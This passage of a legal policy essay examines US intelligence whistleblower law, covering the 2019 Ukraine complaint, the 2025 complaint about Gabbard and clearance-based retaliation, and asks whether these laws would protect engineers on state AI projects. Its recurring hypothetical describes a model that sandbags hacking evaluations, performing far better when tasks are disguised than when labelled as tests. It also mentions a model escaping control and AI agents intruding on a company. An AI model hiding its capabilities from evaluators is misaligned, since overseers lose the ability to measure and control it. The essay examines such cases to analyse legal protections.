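On 3 September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, gave him a second reason by advising that the complaint was not an urgent concern. The office reasoned that the president is not a member of the intelligence community, and that his conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On that reading, Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint. The department instead reviewed it as a possible campaign-finance offence and closed the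 matter that month without finding one.

Atkinson thought the call did fall within the director's responsibilities, because these included protecting elections from foreign interference. He could not overrule Maguire, but he had a duty to report an unresolved dispute, and on 9 September he used it to tell the leaders of the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed, without revealing what it said. He added that previous directors had let complaints go to the committees even when they were not urgent.

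The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, subpoenaed the complaint, and newspapers soon reported that it concerned Trump. Maguire sent it to Congress on 25 September, after the White House had released its record of the call. That was 44 days after the official filed it, about twice the 21 days the statute allows for a credible urgent concern. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him the following February. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

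The argument over Atkinson's conduct resumed in April 2026, when Gabbard's office released documents from the case. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses him of relying on second-hand evidence from politically biased witnesses. According to the release, he interviewed only four people, none of whom had heard the call, and never asked for its record. The complainant also failed to tell Atkinson's investigators about an earlier approach to Democratic staff on the House committee.

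The omission is a fair criticism of the complainant. The objection to second-hand evidence is weaker, because the statute doesn't require first-hand knowledge and gives the inspector general two weeks to judge whether a complaint appears credible. Atkinson told the House committee that he had not established whether the alleged events took place. The White House's own record then showed that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Biden. The release also accuses Atkinson of transmitting the complaint to Congress in defiance of the Justice Department, but Maguire transmitted it.

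### The amendments that followed

In response, Congress used the authorisation act for fiscal 2022 to give inspectors general "sole authority" to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. A director can no longer withhold a credible complaint on the grounds that Justice Department lawyers dispute that it is an urgent concern.

The act for fiscal 2023 widened the definition of an urgent concern, which no longer has to involve classified information. A complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general also no longer has to concern a matter within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence, a limit the Justice Department had relied on in 2019. The problem must still relate to an intelligence activity.

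The main steps were still in place after Congress passed the act for fiscal 2026. A flow chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, shows the same 14-day and seven-day limits. It also shows that a complainant whose allegation does not appear credible must still follow the director's security guidance.

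The 2022 and 2023 acts did not address executive privilege, the other reason for the delay in 2019, or set a deadline for security guidance. Both issues held up the next prominent complaint.

### The complaint of May 2025

In mid-April 2025, an employee of an intelligence agency sent a one-page complaint to the inspector general of the intelligence community. This date comes from Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers to ODNI. The employee completed the submission, with the classified evidence, on 21 May.

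The complaint made two allegations. The first was that officials had limited, for political reasons, who could see a highly classified intelligence report. The second was that an agency's lawyers, with the same kind of motive, had not told the Justice Department about a possible crime. News organisations citing anonymous sources said that the report came from an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals mentioned someone close to Trump. They also said that the complainant accused Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, of blocking the report's circulation to other agencies. AP, which describes these accounts in *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026), could not immediately confirm them. Gabbard denied any wrongdoing.

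Tamara Johnson, a career official, was the acting inspector general. On 4 June she decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. The complainant learned this on 6 June and gave notice the same day that they intended to go to the committees. Johnson's office asked ODNI's acting general counsel for the security guidance.

Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. Her office closed the case that month without investigating further, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026). The complainant could still contact the committees, because that right exists for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible.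 The complainant's lawyers say that nobody told their client about the second finding until February 2026.

The guidance did not come. The inspector general's office asked for it at least once a month, according to a letter that Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, later wrote to Congress (Bertrand 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*). Fox, a former Gabbard aide whom the Senate confirmed in October by 51 votes to 47, blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and staff changes at ODNI. Some officials who had to handle the complaint were not cleared to read it. Fox gained access only in late October, and ODNI's new general counsel, Jack Dever, could not see it until 1 December.

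Fox and Dever raised the matter with Gabbard on 4 December. She promised to give the guidance as soon as practicable, but Dever said later that day that the White House Counsel would first review the complaint for executive privilege. Gabbard's approval arrived on 30 January 2026, eight weeks after the meeting.

According to his office, Fox then hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on Monday, 2 February, the day the Wall Street Journal revealed its existence. This was 257 days after the submission was completed. He showed a heavily redacted copy to the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees) and some of their staff, but not to the full committees, which have about forty members between them. The readers could not take notes and had to return the copy.

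Fox told the lawmakers that the underlying intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint, and that the agency would normally describe such material to the Gang of Eight only in person. He wrote that he probably would not have classed the allegations as an urgent concern himself, but he sent them on out of respect for Johnson's decision, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*.

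### Gabbard's defence

Democrats accused Gabbard of breaking the 21-day rule. She answered on social media that the deadline applies only if the inspector general has found a complaint both urgent and credible (Martina, 2026, *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*). She was right on this point. Johnson never found the complaint credible, so Gabbard had no duty to forward it within seven days.

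Her explanation for the missing guidance is less convincing. She said no inspector general had told her that the complainant wanted to go to Congress, and that she took "immediate action" once she learned on 4 December that her guidance was needed. The inspector general's office had sent its monthly requests to her lawyers, so she may not have seen them. The complainant's lawyers had also written to her on 21 November, through the inspector general, and copied the letter to both committees. Even if she knew nothing before 4 December, another eight weeks passed before she approved the delivery.

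She also denied hiding the complaint in a safe. According to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* (2026), she said she had never possessed it, and that the inspector general had to keep it in a safe because the complainant had included highly sensitive intelligence in it. Dever made the same point to the complainant's lawyers and called this step unprecedented.

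The lawyers, Andrew Bakaj and Mark Zaid, say instead that their client deliberately kept compartmented information out of the original page because they didn't know who in the inspector general's office would read it. The investigators then asked for the evidence and told their client how to submit it. If that account is accurate, the evidence the investigators requested allowed the inspector general to judge the complaint but also made it much harder to send to Congress. An engineer on a state AI project could face the same difficulty if a complaint needed test results to look credible, but including them meant that only a handful of people were allowed to read it.

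Tom Cotton, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said that Gabbard's office had handled the material lawfully. Rick Crawford, his Republican counterpart in the House, agreed that the complaint was not credible. Johnson's findings support Crawford on the first allegation. Neither she nor Fox is known to have concluded whether the second allegation, about an unreported crime, was credible.

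### The dispute over guidance and privilege

The dispute continued after Fox's delivery because the complainant still wanted to speak to the committees in person. On 3 February the lawyers set ODNI a deadline of 6 February. When it passed, they offered the committees an unclassified briefing, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026).

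Dever's reply reached them on the morning of 9 February. He warned that they or their client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material in the briefing, even inadvertently. He argued that showing the complaint to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress, and that the complainant could still tell Congress that a complaint existed. He also pointed out that "the law does not provide a timeline for provision of security guidance".

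Bakaj and Zaid conceded that this might be technically correct, but replied that nobody could reasonably read the law as letting the director wait indefinitely. They added that the law gives her no power to stop a complainant from submitting the whole complaint, whether on grounds of classification or executive privilege. They threatened to sue if the guidance did not arrive by 13 February. The government would presumably have answered that the ICWPA bars judicial review. The lawyers might have replied that the bar covers only actions, and that ignoring a request is a failure to act.

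Meanwhile, members of the Gang of Eight had asked to see the intelligence report behind the complaint. ODNI refused to provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, protested in a letter to Gabbard on 24 February (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They called the refusal unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether the president had asserted the privilege himself.

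Warner and Himes argued that the privilege typically protects discussions between the president and his senior advisers. According to press reports that they could not confirm, the foreigners on the intercepted call had been talking about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. If so, they wrote, the privilege could not apply, because Kushner was not a senior official. They also objected that the complainant had still received no security guidance more than eight months after first asking for it.

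Gabbard left office that year. By 22 June, Warner and Himes were warning the acting director not to use a temporary appointment to make lasting decisions about staff or declassification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*). There was no public sign that the complainant ever received the guidance or met the committees.

The sole authority over urgency that Congress gave inspectors general in 2022 helped this complainant. Johnson's view that the allegations would be urgent if true kept the direct route open, and Fox felt bound by that view although he disagreed with it. But the director still controlled when the complainant could use that route, and White House lawyers could review the complaint before any lawmaker read it. In a state AI project, the official who gives the guidance might also help lead the project.

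### How many complaints reach Congress

The inspector general of the intelligence community received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and forwarded none of them to the director or to Congress. The office covers about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel. Its hotline handled 318 complaints of all kinds in the same six months. The complaint about Gabbard is not among the seven because it arrived in the previous reporting period.

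Some of the seven were poor candidates for the procedure. One concerned an agency's handling of a discrimination case, and Fox judged it to be an individual employment grievance. Another complainant dropped their plan to report to Congress, though Fox's office continued to review the allegations. One case was still open.

Two people were ineligible to use the ICWPA. One alleged that a defence contractor was using Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products and selling them to foreign militaries. The complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community, so Fox's office passed the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law-enforcement agencies.

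The remaining two complaints alleged serious abuses. One complainant said that an intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect information on Americans in violation of the rules. Fox found that no collection had taken place, that witnesses contradicted the complainant and that no records supported the claim. The other complainant accused agency employees of exercising their authority arbitrarily. Fox decided that this complainant was speculating about the employees' motives and had no documents or witnesses to support the accusation. His office received more evidence after the 14 days had passed, and said that it might investigate further under its general powers.

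In both cases Fox cited weak evidence as a reason the complaint was *not an urgent concern*. In 2025 Johnson had asked whether the allegations would be urgent if true, and then separately whether they were credible. The difference matters because, under the office's flow chart, a complainant whose complaint is urgent but does not appear credible can still go to the committees, whereas a finding that a complaint is not urgent ends the ICWPA process.

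DeVine reads the 1998 act more generously. He thinks Congress wanted intelligence staff to be able to report alleged wrongdoing to its committees whether or not officials considered it urgent, as long as the staff protected classified information. Atkinson's account of earlier practice is consistent with this reading. If Fox's approach prevails, inspectors general can block complaints using the power Congress gave them to stop directors from doing so.

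The seven complaints are only part of the total, because staff can also file with their own agency's inspector general. A commonly cited count for 1999 to 2009 is ten ICWPA complaints across all the agencies, four of which inspectors general found credible. More recent totals are hard to establish. A 2019 law required a central system for notifying the intelligence community's inspector general of relevant complaints filed elsewhere, but that inspector general's office admits that it still relies on manually compiled reports from the few offices that take part.

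The office also has trouble getting evidence. Although the law gives it direct access to all the information it needs, whatever the classification or compartment, it has no technical means of reaching most records outside ODNI. It must often request them from parts of an agency that may be close to, or even led by, the people under suspicion. The office acknowledges that this creates opportunities for concealment and can delay its work on urgent concerns. If an engineer alleged that managers on a state AI project had falsified a test, the inspector general might have to ask those managers for the training logs, and would have 14 days to decide whether the allegation was credible.

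## Whether the law would cover AI workers and AI dangers

The ICWPA would be little help to someone on a state AI project run outside the intelligence agencies. That person would depend on other laws, which Congress wrote at different times for civil servants, contractors, nuclear laboratories and intelligence staff. Two people doing identical work on the same model could have different rights because different organisations paid them.

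A hypothetical engineer with a Top Secret clearance tests how well a new model can break into computer networks. The model completes 4 of 50 tasks when the instructions describe them as a test, but 31 when the same tasks are disguised as routine maintenance. The engineer suspects that the model conceals its ability whenever it recognises a test. The managers think the wording of the instructions explains the difference. They order training to continue, and no written rule requires them to stop it.

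The engineer needs someone who may lawfully see the results, and protection from losing the job for showing them. The law forbids reprisal only for a protected disclosure, meaning a report to an authorised recipient by an authorised route. Who counts as an authorised recipient depends on who employs the engineer.

### One engineer, four employers

Suppose the engineer works for the NSA. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the main law for federal employees, excludes the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and four other agencies. FBI staff have a separate law, and a section of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, covers staff of the other six agencies. It forbids managers to punish an employee for a "lawful disclosure" of what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and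 specific danger to public health or safety".

The authorised recipients include the intelligence committees and their individual members. The statute lists them separately from ICWPA complaints, which suggests that Congress meant to protect some direct contact. But the disclosure must still be lawful, and ODNI holds that an employee may take an ICWPA complaint to the committees only after getting the director's security guidance. An engineer who skipped that step and gave classified results to a senator would be taking a risk by relying on an untested reading of the statute.

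The protection is also weak once a manager has broken the rule. Congress left enforcement to the president. Under the 2012 directive that DeVine describes, an inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy, which the agency head must consider but may reject. The employee can then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. The intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene the panel, and the agency head may reject the panel's advice too. A 2014 provision removes the protection if the agency dismisses the employee under certain national-security powers and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days.

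At an Energy Department laboratory, the engineer would probably work for a contractor, because private companies and universities run nearly all of the national laboratories. The U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, which Congress moved within the Code in December 2025, covers people there who work on the department's "defense activities". They may take classified information directly to a member of a congressional committee that oversees the department, or to cleared committee staff, but they must first get guidance from the department's inspector general on how to protect the information.

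This is the clearest lawful way to take a secret to Congress in any of the four jobs, but it doesn't mention danger. The report must contain "direct and specific evidence" of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a false statement to Congress. The engineer would have to argue that continuing the training was gross mismanagement. AI work also might not count as a defence activity. The Department of Energy's 2001 security rules for the programme tied that phrase to work under the Atomic Energy Act. A model that helped design warheads would probably qualify, but a general-purpose model trained in the same building might not.

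The Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), a second set of rules for the department's contractors, does protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, whether the employee tells the employer, a department official or a member of Congress. It does not protect anyone who improperly discloses classified information in making the report. The engineer could therefore show the results to a cleared department official as evidence of danger, but would have to describe the problem as mismanagement to take them to Congress under the defence programme.

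The contractor rules also let employees refuse work that they reasonably fear will seriously injure someone. An AI engineer would first have to ask the employer to remove the danger, and then report it within 30 days of refusing. A court or hearing officer would ask whether a reasonable person would see a substantial risk of a serious accident. This rule suits a technician told to enter a contaminated room better than an engineer who fears what a model might do next year. Even if the engineer refused, a colleague could continue the training.

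The Whistleblower Protection Act (5 U.S.C. § 2302) covers civil-service engineers on a Pentagon programme outside the intelligence agencies. It broadly protects disclosures of unclassified information. In 2003, Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government was about to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because only an agency's regulations, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure.

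The act treats classified information more strictly. The engineer may give it to an inspector general, to an official the agency head has chosen to receive it, or to the Special Counsel, who runs an independent office that investigates reprisals. The engineer may also give it to Congress, but only if "the head of an agency that is not an element of the intelligence community" classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

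The Defense Department as a whole is not part of the intelligence community, though several of its agencies are, so results that the Pentagon itself classified should qualify. Subordinates do nearly all classifying under delegated authority, so the provision would protect almost nothing if it required the secretary to classify the results personally, as a hostile lawyer might argue. It would be a more serious problem if the hacking test came from the NSA, whose director already decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The scores could then carry the NSA's classification, and the act would no longer protect someone who reported them to Congress.

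The president can also narrow the act's coverage. He may exclude any unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which would move its staff to the weaker protection that NSA employees have. He may also exclude individual positions when he decides that "conditions of good administration" warrant it, and the act provides no substitute protection for people in those positions. He must make either exclusion before the alleged reprisal.

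Contractors on the same Pentagon programme come under section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. A soldier working there would rely on a third law, which, according to DeVine, lets members of the armed forces communicate with any member of Congress but contains no procedure for protecting classified information when they do.

Finally, the engineer might work for a private AI company with a classified contract from a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code forbids the company to punish an employee for reporting a substantial and specific danger to any member of Congress, an inspector general, a law-enforcement official or the company's own investigators, among others. If the company retaliates, an inspector general has 180 days to investigate. If the agency has not issued an order within 210 days, the employee can sue and ask for a jury. No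 agreement the employee has signed can waive these rights. The two contractor statutes offer stronger remedies than the other laws that would apply to the engineer.

However, section 4712 creates no right to disclose classified information. If the fact that managers were ignoring a worrying test was unclassified, the engineer could tell a representative about it, but couldn't hand over the classified scores. The section also permits a reprisal when a government official with the necessary authority orders it and leaves the company no choice.

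Neither contractor statute protects an employee of an intelligence contractor whose report concerns an intelligence agency's activity or rests on something the employee learned while working for such an agency. A company engineer who discovered the concealment while working on an NSA contract would lose the right to sue, even if the public was using the same model. Since January 2018, according to DeVine, intelligence contractors have instead had protection similar to that of the agencies' own employees, with equally weak enforcement.

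These laws still leave a gap. The contractor statutes exclude work for all 18 members of the intelligence community, but the 2018 protection covers contractors of only six named agencies and any others the president designates. The State Department's intelligence bureau is one of the 18 but not one of the six. If the bureau hired the company, the engineer might not be covered by either protection and would have only the general ban on reprisal for complaints to the intelligence community's inspector general.

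| Where the engineer works | Main law | Who may receive the report | Deadlines | Can Congress see the classified results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | 50 U.S.C. 3234; ICWPA for the route | Supervisors, agency head, inspectors general, Director of National Intelligence, intelligence committees | 14 and 7 days for an urgent concern | Intelligence committees only, normally by the ICWPA route |
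| Energy Department laboratory, as a contractor's employee | 10 U.S.C. 6242; 10 CFR 708 | Overseeing committees, the department's inspector general, the FBI; under the contractor rules, also the employer and department officials | 90 days to complain of reprisal under the contractor rules | Yes, members and cleared staff of overseeing committees, but danger alone is not enough |
| Pentagon programme outside intelligence, as a civil servant | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Inspector general, Special Counsel, designated officials, Congress | None for making the report | Yes, if a non-intelligence agency classified them and they reveal no sources or methods |
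| The same programme, as a contractor's employee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Any member of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, company investigators | Three years to complain of reprisal; 180 days to investigate; lawsuit possible after 210 | The statute creates no route for them |
| Private company, civilian contract | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | As for the Pentagon contractor | As for the Pentagon contractor | The statute creates no route for them |
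| Private company, NSA contract | 50 U.S.C. 3234; ICWPA for the route | As at the NSA, plus company managers | As at the NSA | As at the NSA |

When only one congressional committee can see the evidence, a right to tell that committee can be more useful to an engineer than a right to tell any member of Congress.

### AI training as an "intelligence activity"

An engineer who works for the NSA or one of its contractors can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act only if the problem they report relates to an "intelligence activity". Nobody has publicly tested whether training a model counts as one.

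The engineer can cite Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981. It defines intelligence activities as everything those agencies may do under the order, including research and development. The ICWPA also covers the "funding, administration, or operations" of an intelligence activity. If the NSA pays for a model for breaking into foreign networks, building the model is arguably part of administering the break-ins.

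A government lawyer could answer that training a general-purpose model is engineering, and becomes an intelligence activity only when an analyst or operator uses the result. The Justice Department took a similarly narrow view in 2019, when it decided that the president's call with Ukraine's leader was outside the statute. According to DeVine, it wrote that the provision "does not cover every alleged violation of federal law or other abuse" that intelligence staff learn about. Congress has since loosened other parts of the definition but left these words in place.

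The engineer has the better argument if the NSA runs the training. Intelligence agencies have always built their own tools, and it would be odd if the committees that approve the money could not hear that a tool was defective. The government has the better argument if the Energy Department or a company trains the model and the NSA is one of several users. The inspector general would decide, because Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to determine what counts as an urgent concern.

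A company engineer might be unable to use either the contractor statutes or the ICWPA to report to Congress. The contractor statutes exclude any report that relates to an "activity" of an intelligence agency, which is a broader term than the "intelligence activity" in the ICWPA's test. A report on training could relate closely enough to the NSA to lose the contractor protection and still fail the ICWPA's test. The 2018 law would protect the engineer for telling an inspector general, but the ICWPA would not require the inspector general to send the report to Congress.

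### Forecasts and policy disputes

The ICWPA also excludes differences of opinion on public policy. Suppose the engineer writes that the model will probably escape human control within two years and that the United States should stop building it. The managers would call this a policy opinion. They would say that governments accept risks in every large weapons programme, and that elected leaders and their appointees decide how much is acceptable. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so if one pessimistic forecast could trigger the procedure, the committees would receive the same argument repeatedly.

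Suppose the engineer leaves out the forecast and reports only that the model completed 4 tasks when told about the test and 31 when not, and that managers still rely on the lower figure. The managers may dispute what the numbers mean, but this is a disagreement about fact, which another team could settle by rerunning the tasks with different wording. The exclusion covers opinions about public policy, not every technical dispute. The definition also includes a "deficiency" in how an intelligence activity operates, which fits a safety test that gives the wrong answer.

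The second version of the complaint would be much safer. It would be safer still if managers had deliberately given Congress only the lower score, because that would itself be an urgent concern. But this version leaves out the engineer's main point, which is that the training should stop. A committee might read it as a measurement problem and ask for a better test.

Even the second version might not protect the engineer from reprisal. DeVine, citing ODNI's guidance, writes that the protections for intelligence staff do not extend to policy disputes or "management disagreements". A manager who ordered training to continue could easily describe the engineer's objection as such a disagreement. The statute's text contains no such exception, so the engineer could reply that a disagreement with management may also reveal a danger.

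Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, a complaint about a lawful policy decision doesn't normally count as a disclosure, but it does if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a substantial and specific danger or another listed wrong. A Pentagon civil servant could therefore criticise the decision to continue training and still be protected, as long as the criticism rested on evidence of danger and went to a permitted recipient.

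### Uncertain risks and the danger test

Most of these laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress used the phrase in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. According to a Senate report from that year, it would protect a nuclear engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who said that the agency was not doing enough for the environment.

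The hypothetical engineer's warning looks more like the nuclear engineer's because it concerns a particular model and set of tests. Like a reactor's cooling system, a model can be dangerous before it has failed. A warning that AI in general might end civilisation looks more like the complaint about the environment.

The courts have since added detail, notably in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. The Interior Department dismissed her after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that, among other problems, too few officers were patrolling a busy parkway. A federal board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. The appeals court in her case said that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Harm that could happen only in speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

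The government would use the first two factors against the engineer. The tests show that the model may be hiding an ability, which does not hurt anyone by itself. For people to be harmed, the managers would have to deploy the model, it would have to attack something without orders, and the monitoring would have to fail. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, the chance of all three would be less than 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a judge might regard any estimate as guesswork.

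The engineer would rely on the third factor. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that shut down hospitals across a country would worry most people more than the near-certainty of a few traffic accidents. The chain of events is also less speculative since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although that incident is not known to have injured anyone. If managers planned to connect the model to live networks next month, the harm would be both serious and soon.

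Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee needs to show only that a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that the danger is real. Disagreement among experts should not defeat the claim, because reasonable observers can differ. On a compartmented project, though, the employee may lack the facts that would make the fear look reasonable, such as results from another team that saw the model attack something.

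The engineer would probably pass the danger test with a documented result from a model that was close to use. The same result from an early training run would be a weaker case, even though a warning at that stage would leave the most time to act. A forecast about models that did not yet exist would probably fail.

The phrase also limits which kinds of danger count. A model that a foreign power could easily steal threatens national security, but the engineer might not be able to show that its theft would endanger public health or safety.

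### What company staff have outside classified work

For staff working on an unclassified model, the main question is whether anyone may punish them for speaking. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, found no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI, although aviation, mining and nuclear power have their own. Most states forbid dismissals that violate public policy, but courts usually expect the employee to identify a law that the employer broke. In July 2024, some OpenAI employees used financial law to complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's restrictive agreements. Wilson and colleagues point out that arguing that a company misled investors would not help its staff if it had made no public safety promises.

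California filled part of this gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier AI developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

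SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The hypothetical engineer, who tests models for dangerous abilities, would probably qualify, but a colleague who noticed the same thing while speeding up the training code might not. Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not name outside evaluators or journalists as recipients, so it would not clearly protect conversations like those OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had with people outside the company.

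SB 53 would help much less on a state project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so a contractor could argue that training a model on federal orders fell outside the law. California's attorney general also has no automatic right to see federal secrets, so the engineer would be making an unauthorised disclosure by sending the test scores to that office.

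The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), it would protect people who report, to government officials or inside the company, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also protect reports of weak security that might let a foreign country steal a model.

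Bullock and Arnold give an example close to the engineer's. A company learns from a safety test that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. It adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, misstates the results in public and releases the model anyway. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, so an employee who told the government might have no remedy if the company fired them. The bill would provide a remedy, but Bullock and Arnold concede that it would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms", because it uses the same danger test as the older statutes.

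The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Even if it passed, the bill would probably do little for the engineer's classified evidence. Bullock and Arnold describe it as protecting people who "lawfully disclose" wrongdoing to the government, and they mention no new right to reveal classified information. The bill would stop companies from using contracts to take away its protections, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement could not prevent an employee from going to a regulator. But revealing classified information would still be a crime even if a government secrecy agreement were cancelled.

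Not all supporters of the bill want it to reach that far. Wilson and colleagues urge Congress to pass it, but they also call national-security carve-outs important tools for limiting the risks of whistleblowing. Such a carve-out would affect few reports at a company that sells chatbots, but on a state project it could cover almost every test result an engineer might want to disclose.

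## How a clearance can be used against someone who objects

Suppose the engineer who suspects a model of hiding its hacking ability takes the test results to an inspector general, as the law requires. Managers are not allowed to dismiss the engineer for that, but on a secret project they may not need to, because the agency can suspend the engineer's clearance.

### Losing the work before losing the job

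When an engineer's clearance is suspended, their badge and computer accounts stop working that day. They can't read their own test results, go to project meetings or, if the whole building is a secure facility, reach their desk. If the engineer is a civil servant, the agency can send them home without pay and later remove them because the job requires a clearance. A contractor can't bill the government for someone who isn't allowed to do the work, so it moves them to unclassified work or lets them go. Neither employer has to record that the engineer is leaving because of a complaint.

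Someone whose clearance is suspended has trouble finding similar work, because other agencies and contractors can see the suspension in shared records and rarely sponsor someone whose case is open. A researcher who leaves OpenAI today can join a competitor, but if the government classified most frontier research, a researcher without a clearance would have few places left to work on it.

A clearance suspension can last for years. The FBI suspended the clearance of Marcus Allen, one of its analysts, in early 2022. It questioned his allegiance because of material he had sent colleagues about the attack on the Capitol, and he said he had only been doing his job. The bureau stopped his pay, then restored his clearance in 2024 and gave him 27 months of back pay.

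Officials judge each person under 13 guidelines, including ones on outside activities and honesty with investigators, and they resolve doubts against the person. An official who wanted to remove the engineer could often find a late tax return or an unreported trip, and might sincerely come to think it mattered. A manager could also leave the clearance alone and end the engineer's access to a single compartment, by saying that the engineer no longer needed to know what was in it.

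### The Egan decision

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court decided how far outsiders may question a clearance decision. The case did not involve whistleblowing. Thomas Egan worked at a base in Washington state that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him the clearance his job required, citing convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, his failure to disclose two earlier gun convictions, and past drinking. It then dismissed him for lacking a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

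The justices held, by five votes to three, that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority to control national-security information comes from the Constitution, through his role as commander in chief, and doesn't depend on Congress. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and officials grant one only when it is "clearly consistent" with national security. They have to predict how someone might behave, perhaps under pressure, and Blackmun thought no outside body without their expertise could judge how much risk was acceptable. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) recounts that the board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed its procedures.

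This rule has a good security argument behind it. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs during the nine years he sold CIA secrets to Moscow. If agencies had to prove their suspicions to an outside tribunal before acting, they would have to leave some people like him in place. But an official who invents a security concern to punish a critic gets the same deference as one with a real suspicion, because nobody outside the agency may weigh the evidence in either case.

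Later courts extended the ruling in *Egan* to people who claimed retaliation. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected the case of Hesse, a State Department employee who said the department had suspended his clearance because he was a whistleblower. The court held that the board could not review that claim. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington went further in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, in an opinion by Judge Katsas. The FBI had revoked Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph examinations, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Lee said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said, but the court held that *Egan* barred his constitutional claims as well as his statutory ones.

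In April 2026 another appeals court dismissed the case of a former Homeland Security employee who said the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. The judges called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). This meant they had the power to hear the case but could not review the clearance decision.

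Courts have kept some power over how agencies make clearance decisions. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed to hear a claim that clearance questionnaires forced employees to incriminate themselves. In 2012 it let Rattigan, an FBI agent, argue that colleagues had started a security investigation against him with information they knew was false. He lost in 2015 because he couldn't prove they knew the information was false.

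Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born physicist at a naval nuclear laboratory in Pennsylvania, had criticised the FBI and American foreign policy in talks at mosques. In 2008 the Energy Department revoked his clearance and invoked national security to deny him a hearing. The appeals court said that it could hear constitutional claims about the process. But it could not decide whether the department had punished him for his speech, because *Egan* barred it from asking whether the department would have revoked his clearance anyway.

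Blackmun wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on national-security decisions unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, and the *Lee* ruling contains a similar reservation. Congress has since banned reprisals through clearance decisions, but it has not let the courts enforce the ban.

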